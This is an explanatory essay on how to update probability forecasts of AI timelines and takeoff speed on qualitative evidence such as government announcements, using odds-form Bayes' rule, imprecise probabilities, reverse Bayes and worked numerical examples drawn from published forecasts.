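# Updating AI takeoff and timeline forecasts on qualitative evidence such as policy announcements

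## What is being forecast, and how evidence changes a probability

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. It assigns a probability to each future year and to the possibility that AI never reaches the milestone. Takeoff is the period between AI that can take over AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Forecasters call a takeoff fast or slow depending on its length, which could be anything from a few months to many years.

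Forecasters mostly revise their AI forecasts in response to measurements, such as the scores of new AI systems on standard tests. Much of the news about AI instead concerns policy events, which are public acts or statements in which a government or an AI company sets out how it will govern, fund or restrain AI. Examples include executive orders, international accords, task forces, export rules and company pledges. Such events could clearly bear on when very capable AI arrives and how fast it then improves. How much they should move a forecast is harder to say, and depends on exactly what is being forecast and on how evidence changes a probability.

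### Milestones, and why date and speed come apart

In April 2025, a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research. Daniel Filan described it as a story with numerical forecasts in the appendices when he interviewed a co-author for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The group uses a sequence of milestones that other forecasters have since adopted.

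The lowest capability milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) for AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than any of those specialists.

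An AC can write all the code for an experiment and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run. The project calls the missing skill research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has that too, it can improve its own successors, and the speed of takeoff then depends largely on how quickly research taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If research taste improves faster, each doubling of research ability takes less time than the last. If it improves more slowly, progress slows down again unless companies add computing power.

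Evidence about when AI will automate coding therefore differs somewhat from evidence about what happens afterwards, and a forecaster can hold separate views on the two. In the project's model, short timelines tend to go with fast takeoffs because some of the same parameters affect both. Kokotajlo has said he is unsure of that link, because if the milestones come late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and takeoff might be extremely fast. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected AC sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI later.

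A single revision can also change the forecast date and the forecast speed in different directions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecast dates slightly earlier. They also changed their model to include the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from a new algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

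### Where the published forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project has the most aggressive of the prominent forecasts at the end of 2026. In November Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They had revised their forecasts sharply after a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the same report, put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028.

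Forecasters with similar medians can still disagree widely about how late a development might arrive, even within one small group. In the August forecasts for AC, which assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Lifland therefore left a one-in-ten chance that AC takes more than four decades, despite sharing a model and most of the data with Kokotajlo.

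The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey of the panel from April and May. Under the survey's demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

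Readers often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying by the probability of the condition gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall probability passes one half between those dates. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

Metaculus, a website where anyone may enter forecasts, falls in between. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes two opposing criticisms of the Metaculus definition of AGI. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so it may be harder to meet than AI that can do remote office work. But it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also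 seem unusually interested in AI.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from how the forecasting question is worded. AI Impacts sent a survey to AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was when all occupations could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. It is hard to see how both dates can be right, and AI Impacts says the reason for so large a gap is unclear.

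The rest is real disagreement, which the record so far doesn't settle. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the Forecasting Research Institute's later dates. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in messy, real research, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right if benchmark scores have risen faster than forecast but AI's usefulness in real work has not kept up with the scores. Either way, a forecaster reading policy news starts from a wide and disputed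 range.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule determines how much a probability should change given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

Scenarios are accounts of AI timeline and takeoff, defined so that exactly one is true. For example, a forecaster might use two scenarios, Fast and Slow, and give Fast a probability of 25% and Slow 75%. These are her priors, the probabilities before the new evidence. The odds of Fast against Slow are then 25 to 75, or 1 to 3.

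Now a government makes an announcement. The forecaster asks how probable the announcement was if Fast is true, and how probable it was if Slow is true. These two numbers are the likelihoods. Say they are 60% and 30%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, here 2, and the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 3. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 40%. This is the posterior, the probability of Fast after the forecaster takes the announcement into account.

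Counting cases shows why the multiplication works. Imagine 400 possible worlds, of which 100 are Fast and 300 are Slow. The announcement happens in 60% of the Fast worlds (60 worlds) and 30% of the Slow worlds (90 worlds). A forecaster who has seen the announcement knows she is in one of those 150 worlds. Sixty of them are Fast, so her probability of Fast is 60 ÷ 150, which is again 40%.

In symbols, with E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given that":

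P(Fast | E) ÷ P(Slow | E) = (P(Fast) ÷ P(Slow)) × (P(E | Fast) ÷ P(E | Slow))

The usual form of Bayes' rule, P(Fast | E) = P(E | Fast) × P(Fast) ÷ P(E), also contains P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this equation by the same equation for Slow cancels P(E). This helps with unusual events, such as a particular accord between two governments, whose overall probability nobody can estimate with confidence. The forecaster only has to judge how many times more probable the event was in one scenario than in the other. Likelihoods of 60% and 30% have the same effect as 6% and 3%, or 0.2% and 0.1%.

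So an event can also be astonishing without carrying any information about the scenarios. Suppose that two hostile governments sign a treaty on AI that had a 1% chance of happening whether Fast or Slow is true. Of the 400 worlds, the treaty happens in one Fast world and three Slow ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds remain 1 to 3. The forecaster has learned something about diplomacy, but her probability for Fast stays at 25%.

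A ratio below 1 lowers the probability. If the announcement were half as probable under Fast as under Slow, odds of 1 to 3 would become 1 to 6, or about 14%.

The change in percentage points also depends on the starting probability. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a forecaster who starts at 5% moves to about 9.5%, and one who starts at 50% moves to 67%. Published forecasts are far apart, so two people can agree completely about what a piece of news means and still report very different changes.

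### Why a policy event is harder to weigh than a score

The arithmetic is simple, and the difficulty is in estimating the likelihoods. Benchmark results make this somewhat easier. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, roughly the figure the experts had expected about seven months later. Because the time horizon has a numerical scale, past measurements and recorded forecasts, anyone can see which direction to update and make a reasonable estimate of how far.

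None of this applies to an announcement such as a new government task force on advanced AI. Such announcements can't be measured on a scale or fitted to a trend line. They may also be made for strategic reasons. A government may want to reassure voters or impress a rival, and a company may make a pledge in the hope of avoiding a law, so the same announcement could be made in several quite different states of the world. Companies have motives for publishing test scores too, but an outside body can repeat the test. There are also few precedents. The natural way to estimate a likelihood is to count how often such announcements were made when AI was close to taking over AI research, and how often when it was not. No government has knowingly been in the first position, so that half of the count is missing.

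In practice, forecasters rely heavily on quantitative evidence, as the AI Futures Project's updates show. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons. They had switched to a new version of METR's time horizon data and added results for newly evaluated models. They had also shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). The fourth reason was more qualitative. Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

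They also mentioned growing revenue, and that some company researchers they respect still expected automated AI research sooner than they themselves did. They gave those researchers' claims a little weight, explaining in a footnote that if nobody at the AI companies thought AC possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must be some evidence for it. This is sound Bayesian reasoning about testimony, but it does not give a likelihood ratio.

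August's reasons were again mostly quantitative. Lifland and colleagues added two new ways of dating AC, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. These inputs involve a fair amount of judgement. For instance, Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate partly in deference to colleagues. But because the inputs are numbers, a critic can change one and see how the date changes.

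One item in the same update is much closer to a policy event. In a section headed "China Wakes Up", *AI 2027* had predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects and give heavy priority to acquiring computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* marks this as a miss because its authors would probably have heard by now. It attaches no probability to the miss and doesn't list it among the reasons for its new dates. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's page called governance and policy "half the battle" and wished that some group would publish timeline updates on them to go with the technical ones.

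## Stating the scenarios and starting without exact probabilities

To use Bayes' rule, a forecaster needs a set of scenarios and a starting probability for each, but with AI she often has neither. The best-known accounts of AI's future are detailed stories, which make poor hypotheses, and experts' probabilities vary enormously with the wording of the question. She can fix the first problem by defining the scenarios carefully, but she mostly has to work around the missing probabilities.

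### Scenarios that exclude each other and cover everything

Exactly one scenario in the set must be true. If two can be true together, some possibilities count twice. If all of them can be false, evidence against one scenario raises the probabilities of the others too much, because some of the probability it loses should go to a possibility that isn't listed.

The easiest way to meet both requirements is to ask yes-or-no questions in order and make sure every answer leads to a scenario. Two questions are enough here. Does a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrive by the end of 2028? If it does, does artificial superintelligence (ASI) follow in less than a year? The answers give three scenarios:

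- **A:** SAR arrives by the end of 2028, and takeoff lasts under a year.
- **B:** SAR arrives by the end of 2028, and takeoff lasts a year or longer, or stalls before ASI.
- **C:** SAR arrives after 2028, or never.

Scenarios A, B and C all assume no deliberate slowdown, such as a pause that governments agree on, and they cover every possibility only if that assumption holds. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 30% chance if there is no slowdown, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown. Her probability that there is no slowdown and A happens is then 80% of 30%, or 24%. The 20% is for outcomes that none of the three scenarios describes.

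The definitions must also cover ambiguous cases. SAR arrives when a company first has it, even if the public finds out months later. Takeoff runs from that date until ASI, so if a company reaches SAR in December 2028 and ASI the following summer, the outcome is scenario A.

Dividing the probability between A and B takes separate evidence about takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow within a year of an Automated Coder, and 60% within three years. SAR comes after the Automated Coder, so the chance of getting from SAR to ASI within a year should be somewhat higher. His estimates also cover both early and late arrivals, while A and B include only early ones. In 17% of all the model's simulations, research feedback was at least as strong as the original *AI 2027* forecast had assumed. The share was 35% among simulations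 that fully automated coding in 2027. But Kokotajlo doubts that early arrival and fast takeoff go together, so people who agree on the date can still disagree about how to divide the probability between A and B.

Many published scenario sets would not work for this purpose. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The centre discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because misuse mattered more to the policymakers it was writing for, though it did not think these futures unlikely. This is a sensible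 way to help people plan, and the centre says its scenarios are not predictive. But a forecaster can't apply Bayes' rule to a set that leaves out likely futures.

Even combinations that look impossible need checking. The centre rules out one developer being a year ahead of every competitor while America has a narrow lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. But it defines a narrow lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Read literally, that definition includes cases where China leads, so a Chinese developer a year ahead of every competitor would meet both conditions.

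### Why a detailed story is a poor hypothesis

It is better to test policy news against scenario A than against the much more vivid *AI 2027*, because every added detail lowers a story's probability. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). With twenty steps, the chance is about 1%.

People don't notice this loss of probability, and detail often makes a story more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability,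 even though relations break off in every case where both events happen.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post giving the personal views of one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the story in *AI 2027* can be improbable and still be more probable than any other story of the same length. *AI 2027* was written by imagining the most plausible next development at each step. Building projects planned this way tend to finish late because something usually goes wrong, even though each particular mishap was unlikely. In AI, the delay could come from a tariff on chips, a war over Taiwan or a strict new law. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed up AI progress, but the author argues that they can't speed it up as much as others can slow it down. He therefore places the most likely single story, in which humans lose control of AI, at the end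 of 2027, and the median at around 2030 or 2031.

The same gap can appear in a distribution over dates. For example, a milestone might have a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030. When the MIRI author looked at the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts for AGI, both peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

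*AI 2027*'s writers hold views of this shape too. One of them, Scott Alexander, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defining it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists each forecaster's most likely year separately from the median. It also corrects several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, which had presented a forecast made with Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

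Using a whole story as the hypothesis is also misleading when evidence arrives. If the hypothesis is all of *AI 2027*, its failed prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects nearly refutes it. But the MIRI author had doubted this step from the start, because he thought China was content to follow closely behind, and he still expected humans to lose control of AI in 2028. He disagreed with many other steps too, yet his date was only months from the story's. So a failed prediction that nearly refutes the story may be only weak evidence about A.

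*AI 2027* is more useful as one of many ways A could come true. To judge likelihoods, a forecaster has to imagine what governments and companies might do if A is true, and reading the scenario helps her do that.

### How wording changes an expert's probability

Once the scenarios are stated, a forecaster can ask an expert for the probability of each, but surveys of AI researchers give good reason to distrust a single answer.

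*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which randomly assigned them different question wordings. As in the later survey by AI Impacts, the dates for tasks and occupations were far apart. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed gaps of more than sixty years.

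Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, and thinking through examples may have changed people's answers. Some respondents may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

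A different effect is easier to translate into a prior. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers for machines that can do all tasks. The first group's median answer was that the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, while the second group's median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30%.

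For the same number of years ahead, one wording produced a probability of 50% and the other 30%. These are odds of 1 to 1 and 3 to 7, which differ by a factor of 2.3. The wording therefore shifted the odds more than a policy event with a likelihood ratio of 2 would.

The analyst's choices also affect the date. Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations and used medians where Grace and colleagues had used means, which gave a 50% date of 2073. A single date also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. In his analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

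The AI Futures Project cites these framing effects as one reason for making its own forecasts instead of deferring to experts. That is fair, but the same effects can influence a forecaster who questions herself. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, but she can at least ask herself both "what is the chance of SAR by the end of 2028?" and "by what date does SAR have a 50% chance?" If her answers are inconsistent, her prior is not precise enough to write down as one number.

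### Ranges, odds and published forecasts

The forecaster's most direct response is to keep her range of priors, update each one separately, and report the resulting posteriors. Philosophers and statisticians call such a range an imprecise probability, and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is the standard treatment.

Suppose the prior for A runs from 10% to 40%, and a government then makes an announcement that was twice as likely under A as under either B or C. The likelihood ratio for A against its rivals is 2, however the remaining probability is divided between B and C. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, and prior odds of 2 to 3 become 4 to 3, so the posterior for A runs from 18% to 57%.

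Although the range is wide, everyone who accepts the ratio should now think A more likely than before, and nobody in the range should think it less than 18% likely. Whether A is more likely than not still depends on the prior.

The philosopher James Joyce defends probability ranges in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), arguing that an exact number claims more than vague evidence can support. Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges guide action poorly. He imagines someone being offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if her probability for the claim runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected loss somewhere in that range, and most theories of imprecise probability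 let her refuse both.

A range also has exact endpoints, and a forecaster who can't defend 25% probably can't defend 10% and 40% either. These are good reasons to pick a single number when a decision requires one, but they matter less when the aim is to tell other people what a piece of news implies.

Comparing odds can be easier than giving a range. A forecaster may have no idea whether A is 10% or 20% likely but feel fairly sure that C is about three times as likely as A. If she also thinks A and B are equally likely, her odds for A, B and C are 1 to 1 to 3. An announcement that is twice as likely under A as under B or C changes the odds to 2 to 1 to 3, which raises A from 20% to 33%. She can also compare just A with C and leave B aside. But the odds between two scenarios don't give the probability of either until she adds the others, and it is easy to forget one that is hard to imagine.

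She could instead borrow a published distribution, which would save her work and which critics could check. Lifland and colleagues report that in August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, which is the combined probability of A and B. By November the whole group had come to see A and B together as likely. Few other published forecasts match the scenarios so closely. Most are about some version of AGI, and they rarely include an estimate of how long takeoff would last if AGI came early.

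A borrowed forecast may also not measure what it seems to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented a result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Respondents had actually estimated what share of the panel would say the world most resembled that scenario. An expert certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", so the figure is not a probability of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording after commenters pointed this out.

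If forecasters had already taken an announcement into account, a reader who updates their forecast on that announcement counts the evidence twice. For news from September 2026, the August distribution is a safer starting point than the November one, which is based on more evidence but may already include the news.

### Reporting the ratio, and reverse Bayes

A forecaster can also publish no prior and report only that an event was, say, twice as likely under A as under its rivals. Many forensic scientists do this when they tell a court how much better the evidence fits one account than another and leave the prior to the court. Readers who give A 5% and readers who give it 50% can both use the ratio. It also helps them locate disagreements, because two people who differ about how likely A is may agree about how strongly the news supports it. But readers can't tell from the ratio alone whether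 A is likely, and people easily mistake "twice as likely under A" for "A is now twice as likely".

Reverse Bayes makes the ratio more useful. Instead of going from a prior to a conclusion, the forecaster picks a conclusion and works out what prior it needs:

prior odds needed = posterior odds wanted ÷ likelihood ratio

For A to be as likely as not, the posterior odds must be 1 to 1. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the prior odds must be 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

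| Likelihood ratio for A against all rivals | Prior needed for A to reach 50% | Prior needed for A to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 73% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 57% |
| 5 | 17% | 44% |
| 10 | 9% | 29% |

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good suggested finding priors by imagining the result of an experiment, asking what one would believe after seeing it, and using Bayes' rule to work backwards. A forecaster who can't put a number on scenario A might ask how strong the evidence would have to be for her to think A as likely as not. If she would need to see an event nine times as likely under A as under its rivals, her prior for A is about 10%.

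Later statisticians have mostly used the method to test claims. In *The Reproducibility of Research and the Misinterpretation of P-Values* (2017), David Colquhoun applied it to results that barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A scientist who wants at most a 5% risk that such a result is a false alarm would need to have been 87% sure the effect was real before running the experiment. Held, Matthews, Ott and Pawel review this line of work in *Reverse-Bayes Methods for Evidence Assessment and Research Synthesis* (2022).

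The same test would be useful for policy commentary. If a columnist writes that a new accord makes A more likely than not, and readers agree that the likelihood ratio is about 2, the columnist must have given A at least 33% beforehand. Even starting from Kokotajlo's August figure of 50% for A and B together, that would require about two thirds of early arrivals to lead to takeoffs of under a year. Whether that share is plausible is a much clearer question for readers to debate than whether the accord is "a big deal". Reverse Bayes does not settle what the prior should be, and someone still has to choose the posterior probability to test. A natural choice is the probability at which a decision would change.

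### A ratio still depends on what is inside a scenario

It would be convenient if likelihood ratios were completely free of priors, but for a broad scenario they aren't. C includes a world in which SAR arrives in early 2029 and a world in which it never arrives, and governments would probably behave very differently in the two. The likelihood under C is an average over everything inside it, weighted by how probable each part is:

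P(E | C) = P(E | C-early) × P(C-early | C) + P(E | C-late) × P(C-late | C)

C-early means SAR arrives from 2029 to 2032, and C-late means it arrives after that or never. For example, E could be the creation of a national task force on superintelligence, with a probability of 60% under A, 50% under C-early and 10% under C-late. One forecaster thinks that if C is true, there is an 80% chance that SAR comes early, so her likelihood of E under C is 42% and her likelihood ratio for A against C is 1.4. Another thinks the chance is only 20%, so his likelihood is 18% and his ratio is 3.3. They agree on the probability of E in every narrow scenario, but she finds the news weak evidence for A over C and he finds it fairly strong.

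Statisticians face this problem when they test hypotheses that leave some quantity unspecified. Kass and Raftery discuss it in *Bayes Factors* (1995) and recommend checking how much the ratio changes under different assumptions. A forecaster can calculate the ratio for two different spreads within C and report both. If the two ratios lead to different conclusions, she should split C in two. She also needs to recalculate before the next event, because the news changes the spread. After the task force, the man who gave C-early a 20% share of C should give it 56%.

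### Ranges that stay wide, or get wider

Evidence often fails to narrow a range of probabilities, even though people expect it to bring opinions together. In the worked example, the range for A correctly widened from 30 percentage points to 39. Multiplying the odds at both ends by 2 kept the top odds six times the bottom odds, and a sixfold difference in odds covers more percentage points near the middle of the scale than near the ends. A likelihood ratio of 20 would have narrowed the range, giving a posterior of 69% to 93%, but policy events are unlikely to be that decisive.

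In the extreme case, a forecaster who claims to know nothing might start with every probability between 0 and 100%. No finite likelihood ratio can narrow that range, because some priors in it will always be so close to 0 or 100% that the evidence barely moves them. She therefore can't learn from evidence unless her starting range excludes some probabilities.

Uncertainty about the ratio widens the range further. If the ratio in the worked example could be anything from 1 to 3, the posterior for A would run from 10% to 67%.

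Sometimes a range widens whatever the news turns out to be. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) analyses this effect, called dilation. Suppose a forecaster gives A exactly 25% and is waiting to hear whether a government will announce a secret review of its AI programme. If A is false, she thinks an announcement has a 30% chance. If A is true, any chance from 10% to 90% seems defensible to her, because alarmed officials might well order a review, or they might be too anxious about secrecy to announce one.

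If the announcement comes, her probability for A goes from 25% to a range of 10% to 50%. If it doesn't, the range is about 5% to 30%. Her estimate becomes less precise either way, and she can work this out before she knows whether the announcement will come.

Roger White argued in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) that dilation is absurd, so we should reject imprecise probabilities. Joyce replies that the wider range is correct, because the person has learned that her question is tied to another she knows very little about. For policy news, Joyce's answer seems closer to the truth. The forecaster doesn't know whether a secret review is a sign of fast progress, and a confident posterior would hide that. She could ignore the review and stay at 25%, but that means judging the likelihood ratio to be about 1, and she should say so. If she can find out why governments have ordered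 such reviews in the past, she may be able to narrow the range.

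## Judging how far a policy event tells the scenarios apart

No table of past frequencies exists for most policy events, so a forecaster has to judge the likelihoods herself. She is less likely to overrate an event if she works in a fixed order:

1. Describe exactly what happened: who did what, with how much money and what legal force.
2. For each scenario, estimate how likely the event was, given what people already knew just before it.
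3. List the other causes that could have produced the same event, and adjust the estimates to allow for them.
4. Divide one likelihood by the other, then see how much the ratio changes if the shakiest estimate is wrong.

The probabilities below are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Other causes, and the right description

Suppose a government announces a $2 billion national computing centre for AI, and the forecaster is comparing scenario A with scenario C. Alarm about fast progress could have led to the announcement, but so could rivalry with another country, lobbying by chip makers or an approaching election. She might give the last three causes chances of 30%, 20% and 20% of producing the announcement, whichever scenario is true. Each looks too weak to explain it alone, but if they work independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 55%. Under A she adds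 alarm, with a 40% chance, and the total rises to 73%. The announcement is therefore about 1.3 times as likely under A as under C. If she had thought only of alarm, she would have taken it as near proof of A.

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) uses a murder case to show why alternatives need to be named. The police find a suspect's glove at the scene. If he is innocent, the glove is still fairly likely to be there when the only other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, but unlikely when the only other suspect is a total stranger. Just as nobody can judge how likely the glove is if he "didn't do it" without asking who else might have, nobody can judge how likely an announcement is if AI is "not close" without asking why else a government would make it.

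What people knew beforehand matters just as much. If a minister had promised the computing centre six months earlier, the announcement was perhaps 90% likely under A and 80% under C. The ratio is only about 1.1 because most of the information came with the promise.

Describing the event too vaguely or too specifically can distort the ratio. "The government supported AI" was almost certain under every scenario, so its ratio is close to 1, even if the particular kind of support was revealing. An over-specific description makes both likelihoods tiny and hard to compare. For example, a minister announcing a $2 billion centre in one particular town on a Tuesday is very unlikely under both A and C. The town and the day are equally likely in both scenarios, so they should cancel out, but someone guessing two tiny probabilities can easily make one three times the other.

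Specific descriptions do more harm when people leave out some of the details. Suppose the minister spoke of a "race to superintelligence", which is twice as likely under A, and also gave a ten-year construction schedule, which is half as likely under A. The two details offset each other, so a commentator who quotes the phrase but omits the schedule doubles the likelihood ratio in favor of A. The forecaster should therefore include every detail whose probability differs between the scenarios and drop the rest. She should also consider how she heard of the event. If she picked the most dramatic announcement of the year, her evidence is that the year's most dramatic announcement was this dramatic, which is much less surprising than an announcement this dramatic on a given day.

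### From capability to announcement

AI progress affects a government announcement through several steps. Companies get results, officials hear about them and form beliefs, politics makes an announcement attractive or unattractive, and the government either makes it or doesn't. Other causes also influence each step, so each one makes the announcement weaker evidence about AI progress.

Take a forecaster comparing a fast takeoff with a slow one. She thinks officials are convinced that AI is about to transform research with probability 0.6 if takeoff will be fast and 0.3 if it will be slow. They make an announcement with probability 0.5 if they are convinced and 0.3 if they are not. The likelihoods are:

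P(announcement | fast) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

P(announcement | slow) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36

The ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.36, or about 1.17. If she knew the officials were convinced, her ratio would be 2. Because she sees only the announcement, her 25% prior for a fast takeoff rises to 28% instead of 40%.

The same numbers can be split into smaller steps. Suppose companies have striking unpublished results with probability 0.8 under a fast takeoff and 0.2 under a slow one. Officials are convinced with probability 0.7 if the results exist and 0.2 if they don't. Political conditions are favourable to an announcement with probability 0.8 if officials are convinced and 0.4 if they aren't. The government makes the announcement with probability 0.6 if conditions are favourable and 0.1 if they aren't.

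| What the forecaster learns | Probability under fast takeoff | Probability under slow takeoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have striking results | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Officials are convinced | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Politics favours an announcement | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| The government makes the announcement | 0.42 | 0.36 | 1.17 |

When each step depends on the scenario only through the step before, the likelihood ratio can't grow along the chain. An announcement is therefore no stronger evidence about takeoff than the officials' beliefs are, however dramatic its wording. Its ratio also can't exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.67, because officials make such announcements with probability 0.5 if they are convinced and 0.3 if they are not.

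The scenario could also lead to the announcement in another way. Rapid progress might put voters out of work, and politicians might respond to those voters without holding any view about takeoff. A forecaster who thinks this likely should include it when she calculates her ratio, which may then be higher.

### Screening off

The table assumes that the forecaster hasn't seen the companies' results. Suppose instead that she has. Officials who have seen such results are convinced with probability 0.7, so they make the announcement with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.44. This probability is the same whether takeoff will be fast or slow, so the ratio is 1.

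The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this screening off in *The Direction of Time* (1956). A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because low air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

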